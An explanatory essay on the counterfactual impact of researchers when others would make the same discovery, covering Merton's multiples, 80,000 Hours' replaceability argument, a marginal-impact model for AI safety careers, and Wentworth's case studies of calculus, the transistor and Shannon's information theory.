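# The counterfactual impact of researchers when others would make the same discovery

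## What it means for a discovery to depend on one researcher

A researcher's counterfactual impact is the difference between how the world goes with that person's work and how it would have gone without it. This difference is particularly hard to judge for discoveries, because scientists working independently often reach the same finding at about the same time. When someone solves an important problem, the published paper looks the same whether the world would otherwise have lacked the solution for fifty years or another researcher already had it half written up.

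Much of the debate takes place in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. In an essay for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation within the movement, Carl Shulman asks how the world will differ if someone takes up one career rather than another. A researcher choosing a problem faces a narrower question, which is how the world will differ if they solve that problem rather than do something else.

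### The comparison and its vocabulary

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, writes the comparison as a subtraction:

Counterfactual impact of a person = value of the world with the person − value of the world without the person

"Value" stands for whatever one is trying to increase, such as lives saved. We can observe the world with the person in it, but we can only estimate what would have happened without them, and that estimate can reverse the judgment of whether they did good. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* gives the example of a bystander who pushes the paramedics aside at an accident and performs CPR. The patient survives with permanent spinal damage, but would have recovered fully if the paramedics had treated them. Although onlookers see a life saved, the difference the bystander made was the spinal injury.

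Sempere's formula compares the actual world with one in which the person is absent altogether, whereas Shulman's question compares it with one in which they do other work. Shulman's version is the useful one for choosing a research problem. It takes the value of the world with a person's action and subtracts the value of the world without it. A mathematician who drops one problem normally turns to another, so the comparison should include whatever she would have achieved there.

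A multiple discovery, or multiple, is a finding that two or more people or groups make independently. A singleton is a discovery that nobody else made or was close to making at the time. The definition rules out discoveries that others were close to making because a rival who was a month behind and gave up does not appear in the journals. The opening post of *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a thread on the web forum LessWrong, asks for singletons and calls them "singular".

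An outcome is overdetermined if it would have happened even with any one of its causes absent. Whether a discovery is overdetermined depends on how one describes the outcome. For example, the max-flow min-cut theorem equates the greatest flow that a network can carry with the capacity of its narrowest bottleneck. According to *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2018), Ford and Fulkerson reported the theorem in 1954, and Anton Kotzig independently proved a restricted version in a doctoral thesis in Bratislava in 1956. That some form of the theorem had been written down by the end of 1956 is overdetermined, because either source would have been enough. That the theorem had been written down by 1955 is a different outcome, and going by these dates, it depended on Ford and Fulkerson. The gap is the time from the date a result appears to the date someone else would have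 produced it, which here is two years.

### Ripe fields and lone geniuses

The older account of discovery credits it to exceptional people. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) name Newton, Darwin and Einstein as its standard examples. If that account is right, a discovery would not have been made without its discoverer, or at least not until someone of equal ability came along. The counterfactual impact of a great scientist would then be close to the whole value of what they found.

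The American sociologist Robert K. Merton argued in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961) that multiples are the normal case and that singletons need special explanation. He claimed that every discovery is in principle a multiple, including those that look like singletons. His explanation, in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), is that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned to the problem.

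Merton argued that a discovery made by only one person can still be a multiple, because publication stops others from making it too. The historian John Hedley Brooke, writing in the *London Review of Books*, counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments: scientists worry so much about priority because they know that rivals are close, and an apparent singleton is a multiple that somebody forestalled. Further evidence comes from work that never reached rivals. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on Merton's thought, cites his example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death. Other scientists made them again, which is about as close as history can come to an experiment in which the first discoverer is absent.

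Merton still thought that individuals make a difference. He considered the dispute between the heroic and social accounts of discovery a false one, and his own theory had a place for genius. In that theory, others would eventually have made all of a genius's discoveries, but it would have taken many lesser scientists.

He also qualified the word "inevitable" more carefully than some who borrow it. He pointed out that a list of multiples records the people who succeeded and usually omits those who worked on the same problem and failed. So nobody knows how many scientists, of what ability, must work on a problem before it is likely to be solved within a given time. If a funding body cuts the number to one or two to avoid duplication, the discovery may no longer be inevitable, "at least during a given interval".

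Merton claimed that others would eventually have made the same discovery, but he did not say how soon, which makes his thesis a weak guide to any one researcher's impact. The claim is also hard to refute, because any discovery made by only one researcher can be explained by rivals having quit. Merton himself called his hypothesis "apparently incorrigible". Counts of independent discoveries don't settle the matter because they depend heavily on method. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Matt Clancy describes one search that would naively put the share of biomedical papers with an independent twin at about 0.03%, but he does not trust that figure as an estimate of the true rate. In a field with many able people and the right tools, a researcher should still presume that somebody else could find the same thing, and should ask how soon.

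### Replacing a worker and replacing a result

Career advice often fails to separate whether someone else would fill your post from whether someone else would reach your result. Effective Altruism Concepts, an online glossary, defines being replaceable as a situation in which somebody else will take the action if you do not, which covers both. Within a few paragraphs, 80,000 Hours warns that in a crowded area someone else would probably have done the same thing "soon afterwards" and then compares you with the person who would have had your job, who is usually a different person.

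Suppose that a researcher, A, turns down a fellowship, and the institute offers it to the runner-up, C, who accepts the same week. C has other interests and never works on the problem that A would have solved. B, who lives in another country and never applied for the fellowship, has been working on that problem for a year and solves it eighteen months after A would have, even though the fellowship was filled within days. The reverse can also happen. If A works alone on savings, there is no post to fill, but B may still publish the result within a month of when A would have.

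The distinction hardly matters for a surgeon, because whoever takes the job operates on much the same patients. But a research post does not determine what its holder will find, so knowing about the post, such as how many good applicants it had, is little help in judging whether someone else would have reached the same result. That depends on who else is working on the problem, what they already have, and whether a new tool or theorem has just brought the answer within reach. A full comparison still has to include both B's work and C's, since both exist in the world where A declines.

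### Why AI alignment makes the question hard

This question is of particular interest to researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people supervising them. Many of these researchers describe their field as preparadigmatic. The term comes from the work of the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that a mature science has a paradigm, a shared stock of problems, methods and model solutions. Researchers in a preparadigmatic field have no such stock, and they disagree about which problems matter and what would count as solving one.

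A foundational alignment result would be a concept, theorem or method that much later work in the field would build on. One candidate is logical induction, a computable procedure for assigning probabilities to logical statements, developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California. A contributor to the forum thread *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* had assumed that no such procedure could exist, because a standard kind of argument in logic seemed to rule it out. After comparing the result with earlier work on betting and probability, the contributor judged that nobody else had been close to it before Scott Garrabrant, its lead author. This is one reader's opinion, and nobody in the thread checked it against the notebooks of possible rivals.

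Gaps may be longer in a preparadigmatic field, because Merton required that a good number of investigators focus on the same problem, and people who cannot agree on the problems will tend to scatter. But there is a reason from mathematics to expect shorter gaps. Whitty quotes the graph theorist Frank Harary, who thought independent discovery "more the rule than the exception" in a field growing as fast as his own, and suggests that clever newcomers to a young subject will each uncover some of the same basic truths. Graph theorists could recognise one another's questions, however, so the comparison with alignment probably holds better for results that answer a question several people are already asking than for those whose main achievement is to frame the question.

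Alignment researchers also argue about AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI systems will reach a given ability, such as doing most human intellectual work. Forecasters usually assign probabilities to a range of dates. Timelines affect how much a gap of a few years matters, because three years is a small part of a forty-year wait but most of a four-year one.

### What "B would have done it anyway" leaves open

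In the simplest case, researcher A publishes a result at time t1, and a rival, B, working independently, would have published it at t2. The gap is t2 − t1. Saying that B would have done it anyway means only that B would have published at some point, which could be two weeks after t1 or thirty years after. Shulman says that others would eventually have made the discoveries of Norman Borlaug, the agronomist who bred the key strain of wheat behind the Green Revolution. In the same essay, he credits Borlaug with moving progress forward by years and very likely saving millions of lives.

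The size of the gap is hard to learn because A's paper, which records t1, can change what B does. After reading it, B may drop the project, so that t2 is never recorded, or may rush an unfinished draft into print, so that B's actual date is earlier than the true t2. The gap is easier to measure when the first result lay unread, as a contributor to *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* observes of Gregor Mendel, whose laws of heredity several scientists rediscovered decades later. That gap is long and fairly well measured. But a long gap matters only if people use the result during it, and the contributor doubts that Mendel's work made much difference, since it was neglected in the meantime.

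Apart from bringing a discovery forward, A may save B time and funding. Without A, B would have to finish the work, which may take another year and another grant. A's paper frees B to work on something else, and what B then does counts towards A's impact. But A's own time also has to be counted, since A might have spent it on a problem with no known rival. A second discovery can also be useful if it does happen. Merton argued against the inference that all co-discoverers but one are superfluous, because scientists often overlook a finding the first time, and a second, independent announcement makes it more likely that others will hear of it and helps to confirm that it is true.

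A researcher can also affect the form in which a result arrives. Kotzig's version of the max-flow theorem was narrower than Ford and Fulkerson's. Kuhn, whom Whitty quotes, denied that the several discoverers of energy conservation had discovered the same thing. He saw instead the rapid and disorderly appearance of pieces that others soon assembled into the theory. Li and colleagues imagine a world in which Alonzo Church's lambda calculus had prevailed over Alan Turing's machines as the framework for its branch of logic. They write that science would still have advanced, which seems right, but the next researchers would have started from different tools. In a field without settled concepts, the form of a result could matter more than its date. If the first adequate framing of a problem determines what everyone works on for the next decade, the researcher who provides it may have considerable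 impact even when another is only a week behind.

A researcher's counterfactual impact may also be negative. 80,000 Hours warns that a new project can stop someone else from starting a better version of it. The same could happen with an idea. If one researcher publishes a usable definition and the field adopts it, another who was a few months from a better one might read the paper and move on to something else.

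## The replaceability argument in career advice

80,000 Hours first applied counterfactual reasoning to jobs rather than to discoveries. Its standard example was a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had turned the job down, another surgeon would probably have taken it and operated on most of the same patients, so her counterfactual impact is less than 100 lives. Benjamin Todd, the organisation's founder, restated this replaceability argument in 2015 in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, but by then he thought people had drawn far too much from it.

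### Surgeons, charity workers and donors

*Replaceability* (2012), an early blog post on the subject, gives the example of a surgeon who performs two life-saving operations a week, 45 weeks a year, from age 25 to 70, or about 4,000 in total. If she retires at 47, other surgeons work longer hours until the hospital hires somebody new, and they save the roughly 2,000 patients she would have treated. Her impact over a career is therefore the number of lives she saves minus the number her replacement would have saved. If she saves 4,400 people and her replacement would have saved 4,000, she adds 400. If she saves only 3,600, 400 fewer people survive because she became a surgeon.

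The subtraction makes her work easier to match by donating. By the post's estimate, a donor would have had to give $200,000 a year for forty years to save 4,000 lives through the charity then ranked highest by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Saving 400 would have taken only $20,000 a year, which many surgeons could afford.

The replaceability argument came to support earning to give, which 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* defines as taking a job that pays more than you would otherwise earn and donating much of the extra to people working on pressing problems. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) gives the example of Sophie, a graduate who could work as a doctor for a charity in the developing world or earn $150,000 a year and donate two thirds of it. As a charity doctor she would save ten lives a week, but such posts attract many applicants, and the runner-up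 might save nine. If she took the lucrative job, most of her donations would probably not otherwise be made, because whoever took the job in her place would probably give away very little.

Replaceability contributes less to MacAskill's case than this example suggests. He guesses that Sophie's donations could pay for two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and that half the benefit of her own charity work would have happened anyway. He concludes that she would do 40 times as much good by donating (2 × 10 × 2). The figure would still be 20 if nobody could have replaced her at the charity.

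### Todd's correction

Todd objected to two uses of the argument. People considering harmful but well-paid jobs reasoned that somebody else would do the harm if they did not, and people considering jobs at effective charities reasoned the same way about the good they would do. Both conclusions require replaceability to remove nearly all of a person's impact, but the argument shows only that it removes some. If half of a large benefit or harm remains, it is still large. Todd also objected to the first use on moral grounds, arguing that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to do so.

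He also gave reasons to expect much of the impact to remain. One is that the employer may not find anyone else suitable at the same salary. Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020), in *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, discuss a recruitment round at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation. More than a hundred applicants had very strong CVs. The foundation gave about a dozen of them trials lasting several months, but hired only five. Todd infers that it would have hired more if it had found suitable people, since it had the money. He admits that he does not know its reasons, and the time needed to train new staff may also have limited hiring.

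Even when there is a runner-up, the best candidate may be much better. Todd thinks it plausible that the top candidate would have twice the impact of the marginal one, in which case replaceability would reduce the top candidate's impact by at most half. He suggests that ability may be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people are many times as productive as the typical person. The gaps between the very best are then wider than the gaps in the middle, so a job can attract hundreds of applicants and still have no close second. The factor of two is his impression from hiring rounds, and it depends on employers being able to tell who is best.

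The runner-up is free to work elsewhere, and MacAskill's figures show how much this can matter. Sophie saves ten lives a week where the runner-up would have saved nine, so she seems to add one. But suppose the runner-up joins a second charity, which would otherwise have left its post empty, and saves seven lives a week there. The two charities then save seventeen lives a week, compared with nine without Sophie, so she adds eight. If the second charity would otherwise have hired someone who saved six lives a week, and that person now takes an office job instead, the total without Sophie is fifteen and she adds only two. In practice, each person who moves may displace another, and nobody can trace these effects very far.

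Todd ended with an apology. In its early days, 80,000 Hours had sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact was typically near zero, and had used this to partly defend taking potentially harmful jobs. It had then been slow to correct people it knew were misusing the argument. He feared that some of them had passed up jobs at high-impact organisations as a result, including 80,000 Hours.

He still gave the argument some weight. Donations are harder to replace than most work, but he now considered this a fairly weak reason for earning to give, compared with the freedom to move money to the most pressing cause. He suggested that people choosing a job ask the employer what it would do if it could not hire them. Failing that, he would look at things easier to judge, such as how well the job suits them and whether the organisation does important work.

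### Counting the extra jobs

Economists have a way to avoid following the chain, which is to ask how many more jobs of a given kind exist once one more person has entered the market. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, published the year before Todd's correction, answers with the textbook model of supply and demand. A newcomer pushes wages down very slightly. Employers respond by creating jobs, and some existing workers respond by leaving for other industries. Wages stop falling when the new jobs and the departures together make room for one person. If employers create d jobs for each small step down in wages, and s workers leave, then

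Extra jobs = d ÷ (d + s)

If employers and workers respond equally, the newcomer adds half a job on average. Most employers would not notice one more applicant, but if a thousand more would change how many people they hire, each applicant has a thousandth of that effect in expectation.

How much a newcomer adds to the workforce varies widely between occupations. Where a government or professional body fixes the number of places, as with medical training in Britain, a newcomer adds close to nothing. Bankers and consultants can easily move to other industries, so a newcomer there probably adds less than half a job. The analysis draws here on the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote about replaceability in 2013 and observed that most workers have transferable skills and that people do not choose jobs for pay alone. Charity workers who care about the cause tend to stay when wages fall, so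 a newcomer to that sector may add between half a job and a whole one.

The analysis adopts Gregory Lewis's estimate of 0.6 for qualified doctors in Britain. That would make 60 of the surgeon's 100 operations additional if the extra post were as useful as the average one. It is probably less useful, because hospitals presumably staff the most urgent surgery first.

All these figures are educated guesses, because economists have seldom measured how workers and employers in a particular occupation respond to wages, and their estimates can differ widely. Sullivan estimated in 1989 that a 1% rise in a hospital's wages increases its supply of nurses by 1.3% to 3.8%, whereas in 2010 Staiger and colleagues estimated an increase of 0.1%.

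Some employers do not fit the model. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Ben Kuhn describes threshold hiring, in which a firm takes on everyone who clears a certain bar, so if you decline, it has one employee fewer. Kuhn suspects this is common among the software and finance firms that suit earning to give, though he calls his evidence highly anecdotal. AI safety seems to have worked similarly in 2020, when Todd told Koehler that anyone above the required standard could usually find a job. Todd said new graduates without specialist skills were, if anything, finding it harder than in 2016.

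### From jobs to discoveries

The research equivalent of an unfilled post is a problem that nobody else is working on, but this is harder to recognise. An employer knows when no suitable candidate has applied, whereas a researcher has no list of the people working on the same problem, and rivals may keep quiet about it. The equivalent of Todd's advice to ask the employer is to ask others in the field, which will turn up the well-known groups but miss people such as a doctoral student in another country.

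A researcher who is beaten to a discovery can do good elsewhere, just as a rejected job candidate can. But the runner-up for a job hears within weeks and loses little time, whereas the researcher usually hears only when the first paper appears. If their project needs twelve months and the paper comes out ten months in, the first discoverer has freed only two months of their time. Announcing one's own project early would free more, though it might also help a rival finish first.

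Todd's point about the quality of the next candidate changes more when applied to discoveries, because the next discoverer is later rather than worse. A worse surgeon loses more patients for as long as she holds the post, whereas a slower mathematician eventually proves the same theorem, and the proof is just as good. The loss from a delayed discovery ends when the second person makes it, and its size depends on the value of having the discovery sooner.

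A discoverer may also have several possible replacements, and the one who matters is whoever would have finished next. Heavy-tailed ability therefore does less to make top researchers hard to replace. Even if a researcher is twice as productive as anyone else in the field, one of three or four others working on the same problem may be likely to solve it nearly as soon.

80,000 Hours warns about crowded areas, so its main practical advice is to look for neglected problems and careers. To see how strong the effect of crowding could be, suppose that a group working alone would need twenty years on average to solve a problem, with the same chance of success every month. If ten such groups work independently, the first will succeed after two years on average. With forty groups, it takes six months. The calculation fails if all the groups are waiting for the same missing tool, because extra groups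 make no difference until the tool arrives. Several groups may then finish almost together.

80,000 Hours also still makes Todd's point about displacement, saying that it can be worth taking a job you would do no better than the person who would otherwise have it, if that frees them for something more useful. It adds that what matters is how much good gets done, whoever does it. An assistant who saves an outstanding researcher a tenth of her time may achieve a tenth as much as she does. Someone who expects others to reach a result soon could therefore do more by helping them than by racing them.

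Crowding reduces a discoverer's impact but does not eliminate it, and even half of a large impact is still large. On the podcast EconTalk (2026), Todd discussed Jeff Bezos and online bookselling. He said that in a market where the winner takes nearly everything, the first company collects huge profits for something that another company would have done "at some point afterwards". But he thought that at this scale even a small speed-up was probably significant. Likewise, a researcher who publishes a dangerous method because others would have found it anyway is still responsible for making it available months early.

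### One more researcher in AI safety

Anyone considering a career in AI safety has to combine these questions with guesses about the danger itself. Suppose there is a 20% chance that advanced AI will be misaligned and cause a disaster unless safety researchers prevent it, and that a field of 1,000 researchers would have a 10% chance of preventing that disaster. Together they lower the risk by two percentage points. Dividing by 1,000 gives each researcher a 1 in 50,000 chance of making the difference.

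This is the average contribution, and someone deciding whether to join needs the marginal one, which is what the 1,001st researcher would add. The marginal figure is probably lower, because the first 500 people take the most promising problems and would achieve more than half of what 1,000 achieve. One way to correct for this is to assume that each newcomer adds slightly less than the last, by a constant proportion:

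Effect of n researchers = M × (1 − e^(−kn))

M is the most that any number of researchers could achieve, and k sets how quickly the returns fall. It is hard to guess k directly, but it follows from an easier question, which is how much of its effect the field would keep at half its size. Suppose the answer is 75%. Then e^(−500k) is 1/3, which makes 1,000k about 2.2. The marginal contribution divided by the average one is

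1,000k × e^(−1,000k) ÷ (1 − e^(−1,000k)) = 2.2 × (1/9) ÷ (8/9) ≈ 0.27

So the newcomer adds about 27% of the average, and the chance of making the difference falls from 1 in 50,000 to roughly 1 in 180,000. The result depends heavily on the guess about halving:

| Share of its effect that half the field would keep | Marginal contribution as a share of the average | Newcomer's chance of making the difference |
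|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 1 in 77,000 |
| 75% | 27% | 1 in 180,000 |
| 90% | 5% | 1 in 910,000 |

The exact shape of the curve matters less. If each doubling of the field instead prevented the same additional share of disasters, and a field half the size still had 75% of the effect, the newcomer would add about 36% of the average contribution rather than 27%.

This correction assumes that the field grows by one researcher. If taking the job adds only half a researcher, because somebody else would often have filled the post, then 1 in 180,000 becomes 1 in 360,000. Under threshold hiring, where employers hire everyone who meets a set standard, the estimate needs little adjustment for replaceability. The estimate also treats all researchers as equally productive. If a few researchers do most of the useful work, a newcomer who knows nothing about her own ability should still expect to contribute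 as much as the mean newcomer, although she will probably contribute less.

If the disaster would kill all eight billion people, even the corrected figure of a 1 in 180,000 chance of preventing it would save about 44,000 lives in expectation, compared with 400 for the unusually good surgeon. But this assumes that the field has a 10% chance of preventing the disaster, which nobody has measured. If that chance were 0.1%, the researcher would save about 440 lives, much the same as the surgeon. The researcher's impact would be negative if the research did more to make dangerous systems commercially useful than to make them safe.

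The model also leaves out timing. Returns fall partly because researchers in a larger field are more likely to find what a colleague would have found anyway, but the curve doesn't show whether that colleague was two months or ten years behind. A newcomer whose best result would otherwise have appeared two years later might add almost nothing to the field's chances, or a great deal if the dangerous systems arrive within those two years.

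## The view that discoveries others were close to count for little

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, judges a discovery mainly by how far behind the next person was. In *Leading The Parade* (2024), he compares most famous scientists to the person who walks in front of a marching band waving a stick. If the leader wandered down a side street, he supposes, the band would hesitate and then carry on along the planned route. (A reader who leads parades at a renaissance fair replied that theirs goes wherever they take it.)

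### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth asks how many years later a discovery would have come if its discoverer had worked on something else. The delay would probably have been short if somebody else made the discovery earlier or at about the same time, or if it came soon after something that made it possible, such as a new instrument. Based on these signs, he thinks that most major discoveries would have come fairly soon anyway and that fame is a very poor guide to who made a difference. He gives short delays little weight, but critics reply that small speed-ups across many discoveries add up.

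This view changes what a researcher can learn from history. Someone who wants to know what produces important research might study Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, and copy how it was managed. Wentworth objects that others would soon have made most of the discoveries that made Bell Labs famous, so its methods may only help people make discoveries slightly earlier. He would study singletons instead. If even the greatest researchers brought their discoveries forward by only ten years, then ten years is a large effect, and the few people who managed it are worth studying closely. He doesn't know whether ten years is the upper limit, because he has never seen anyone take a long list of discoveries and estimate how much later each would otherwise have been made. When he tried this with the AI model GPT-4, it gave much the same generic argument about multiple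 discovery for almost every item.

On this view, alignment researchers should avoid problems that others are about to solve. Suppose a researcher has an even chance of being first to a popular result, which a rival would otherwise publish six months later. On average, she brings it forward by three months. If she instead has a 5% chance of solving a problem that nobody else has noticed, and that would otherwise go unsolved for another twenty years, she brings the solution forward by a year on average. If the two results matter equally, the neglected problem is four times as good a choice. But if her chance of solving it is only 1%, the popular one is slightly better.

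The advice also assumes that alignment has problems of this sort. Wentworth asks whether the field is more like information theory, which he credits almost entirely to one man, or more like a subject to which many people each contribute a little.

### Calculus and the transistor

Wentworth's standard example of a discovery that would have been made anyway is calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed independently. Without Newton, we would still have got calculus from Leibniz. Wentworth also argues that since two people found it at about the same time, it would be surprising if nobody else was close, so calculus would have appeared soon even without either of them.

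Newton and Leibniz were further apart than this suggests. Newton had the main ideas of calculus by 1666 and Leibniz had his by about 1675, so Newton's lead was nearly the ten years that Wentworth thinks may be the most anyone has achieved. But Newton kept his work largely to himself and Leibniz published first, in 1684, so Newton's lead did little for other mathematicians. Wentworth seems right that Newton's counterfactual impact on calculus was small, but Newton's secrecy explains this better than how close Leibniz was.

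The transistor is a clearer case. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built the first one at Bell Labs in late 1947 by placing two metal contacts close together on a piece of germanium. Wentworth notes that the team worried that other laboratories, such as Purdue University's, would beat them. Their colleague William Shockley, unhappy at being left out, produced a different design within months. Wentworth considers this almost as good as evidence of a simultaneous discovery.

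Two German physicists working near Paris, Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, had essentially the same transistor before Bell Labs announced its own, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Brothers of Invention*. The Computer History Museum's *1948* dates their first consistent results to June 1948, about six months after Bardeen and Brattain's. Both men had worked on semiconductor materials during the German radar effort, and Mataré got reliable amplification only when Welker supplied purer germanium, so this invention also came soon after the advance that made it possible. Their employer rushed the device into production, and by mid-1949 the French telephone system was getting thousands of them. Without Bardeen and Brattain, there would still have been a transistor in 1948, although a small group in postwar France might have developed it more slowly than Bell Labs did.

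### Was Shannon alone?

Wentworth's main example of a singleton is information theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948 while at Bell Labs. Wentworth says engineers had assumed that different kinds of signal needed different kinds of hardware. Shannon showed that one unit, the bit, measures both what a source produces and what a channel can carry. A source's entropy is the average number of bits needed to describe each symbol it produces, and a channel's capacity is the number of bits it can carry reliably.

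Shannon's source coding theorem states that one can compress messages down to their entropy but no further. His noisy-channel coding theorem states that one can make errors as rare as one likes, despite the noise, by encoding long stretches of a message together, provided the transmission rate is below the channel's capacity. No code can do this at rates above capacity.

Wentworth points out that Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley laid the foundations of information theory about twenty years before Shannon's work, and that as far as he knows, nobody made much progress in between. He sees no new demand, data or tool that would explain why the theory appeared when it did. He concludes that without Shannon it would probably have taken decades longer.

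The best-known result in Shannon's paper had many rivals, however. For a channel with a common type of random noise, the capacity is

C = W × log₂(1 + P/N)

where W is the bandwidth in hertz, P is the power of the signal and N is the power of the noise. A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as powerful as the noise could carry about 30,000 bits a second.

Rioul and Magossi (2014), in *On Shannon's Formula and Hartley's Rule*, describe several other derivations of Shannon's formula, or a very similar one, from the same year as his paper. The French engineer Jacques Laplume published one in April, three months before the first part of Shannon's paper. C. W. Earp published another in June and claimed to have written it in October 1946. William Tuller defended a thesis containing a version the same month, and André Clavier published his in December. In a talk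 titled *Shannon 100*, Rioul counts at least seven authors besides Shannon.

Some of these authors knew of one another's work. Stanford Goldman, who published in May, had first learned of the formula from Tuller, and Clavier and Shannon had spoken at the same meeting in New York in November 1947. Tuller has a better claim to independence. By his own account, he had just finished the basic work when he heard in spring 1946 that Shannon was working on the subject, and he learned no details until the summer of 1948.

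Most of the rivals started from the number of signal levels a receiver can tell apart. If the signal can be S volts high and the noise blurs it by N volts, there are about 1 + S/N distinguishable levels, and each pulse carries log₂(1 + S/N) bits. A signal seven times as high as the noise gives eight levels, or three bits. Engineers later called this formula Hartley's rule, but Rioul and Magossi found no mention of noise in Hartley's 1928 paper, where he measured information by the logarithm of the number of possible messages. Shannon said in 1984 that Hartley's paper had inspired him but left out noise, probability and the question of the best encoding.

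Rioul and Magossi prove that Hartley's rule gives the exact capacity of a channel with a different type of noise. But the rivals' argument was about reading one pulse at a time, and they did not show that a better code could make errors as rare as one likes, or that no code could exceed the limit. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, came closest to Shannon. He derived the same formula using probabilities and a measure of information much like Shannon's, but he did not base it on a precise communication problem. Kline (2004), in *What Is Information Theory a Theory Of*, also treats the two men's measures as independent, with different origins.

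Fano (1949) also came close to the source coding theorem. In *The Transmission of Information*, he studied how to encode messages efficiently when there is no noise. He divided the possible messages into two groups of equal total probability, recorded the choice of group as one binary digit, and repeated the process within each group, so common messages get short codes. Four messages with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 need 1.75 digits on average, instead of two if every code had the same length. Fano's report came out eight months after the first part of Shannon's paper, and he acknowledged that Shannon and Wiener had already published most of the results. He also took the word "bit" from Shannon, so it is hard to tell how much he would have done alone.

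That leaves the noisy-channel coding theorem as the best candidate for a singleton. One of Wentworth's readers suggested that Alan Turing had been close to information theory. Turing measured the weight of evidence in a unit he called the ban, where one ban makes a hypothesis ten times as likely. The scale is logarithmic, so he could add separate pieces of evidence instead of multiplying them. The ban is related to the bit, but Hartley had already used logarithms, and a unit of evidence is not enough to work out how much information a noisy channel can carry.

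Wentworth's claim that there was no new demand is weaker. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) opens by saying that new methods of modulation, which trade bandwidth against noise, had "intensified the interest in a general theory of communication". According to *Engineering Theory and Mathematics in the Early Development of Information Theory* (Varshney, 2004), at least seven researchers, including Shannon, recognised the need for such a theory by the late 1940s. Few people may have been looking for one during much of the twenty years after Hartley's paper, so those years are a poor guide to how long others would have needed to find it.

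Rioul and Magossi quote two experts who disagreed about whether the time was ripe. Lars Lundheim thought it was, and Robert McEliece thought it was not. Both may be right, since Lundheim was writing about the formula and McEliece about Shannon's results as a whole. The formula was overdetermined in 1948, but there is no similar evidence that anyone else was about to prove the noisy-channel theorem.

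Wentworth also cites the error-correcting codes that followed Shannon's theory. In 1950 Richard Hamming, who shared an office with Shannon, introduced the first efficient one, which protects four binary digits by adding three more. Wentworth infers that such codes depended on the theory, because nobody had come up with anything comparable before. A critic replied that they were of little use before digital computers, and that an engineer could have found one by hand. Even a cruder scheme, sending the four digits twice with a check digit each time, needs only ten digits, compared with Hamming's seven. Wentworth answered that nineteenth-century telegraph companies would have gained from better codes on their slow and noisy transatlantic cables. That is a fair reply, but because Hamming worked beside Shannon, his success does not show how long an outsider would have taken.

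### Other candidates

When Wentworth asked forum readers for singletons, he offered three examples besides Shannon: Einstein's special relativity, penicillin, and Louis Pasteur's work on the germ theory of disease. He thought important ingredients for each had been available for decades. McEliece agrees with him about Shannon but gives special relativity as an example of a discovery for which the times were ripe.

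Wentworth added a list of candidates suggested by AI models, and readers soon challenged several. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials, shortly after he first liquefied helium. Other physicists were already studying resistance at low temperatures. A group at Princeton was preparing to look for the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation left over from the early universe, when researchers at Bell Labs detected it.

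One reply proposed singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. In a neural network, many different parameter settings can produce the same behaviour, which breaks an assumption of standard statistics. Watanabe's theory describes such models with a number, λ. The volume of settings whose error is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε approaches zero. λ is d/2 in an ordinary model with d parameters but can be much smaller in a neural network, which can then generalise better than its number of parameters would suggest.

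The contributor who suggested Watanabe's theory knew of nobody else producing the same mathematics. Another reader called it the first highly accurate model of the breadth of minima, but a third thought it mainly extended an older derivation and did not explain why neural networks generalise as well as they do. If the third reader is right, Watanabe may have had no close rivals partly because few people needed the result.

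### How many others could have done it

Two people making the same discovery does not prove that a third was close. One reader doubted that more than about five people in Newton's time could have come up with calculus, and asked why only two did. The reader also pointed out that Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* about a year and a half after he and Alfred Russel Wallace announced natural selection, and that nobody else published on it in between. But this is weak evidence that nobody else was close, since anyone else who had been working on the idea could no longer be first.

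The objection barely affects Newton's own impact, which depends on how long the world would have waited for Leibniz. It matters more to the question of whether calculus would have come soon without either man. Suppose that n people are capable of making a discovery, and that each has the same chance of making it every year. The average wait between the second and third discoverers is then (n − 1)/(n − 2) times the average wait between the first and second. If the first two are ten years apart on average and five people are capable, the third arrives on average about thirteen years after the second. With three capable people, the average wait is twenty years, and with two there is no third. Wentworth's inference therefore holds unless very few people are capable of the discovery, although a single observed gap is a poor guide to the average.

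Other readers thought it unfair to dismiss people who had chosen an important problem and solved it. One preferred to estimate how many people would have worked out calculus within some period and divide the credit by that number, instead of giving Newton and Leibniz half each. Wentworth, however, mainly wants to know which ways of working produce discoveries that would not otherwise happen, and dividing credit does not answer that question.

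### Why singletons are hard to verify

A single document from a rival can establish a multiple, but nobody can search all unpublished work to prove that a singleton had no rivals. Even a thorough search would miss Merton's forestalled rivals. One contributor to the forum thread tentatively suggested that a 2021 model of how alien civilisations spread, by the economist Robin Hanson and his colleagues, was a singleton. Another reader replied with their own rough draft from 2016 on much the same question. It was less detailed than Hanson's paper, and the reader had dropped it after finding nobody who was interested. Without that reply, the draft would have remained unknown.

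Rivals might say they were nowhere near a result just to be gracious, and they can't know what their own students would have found a year later.

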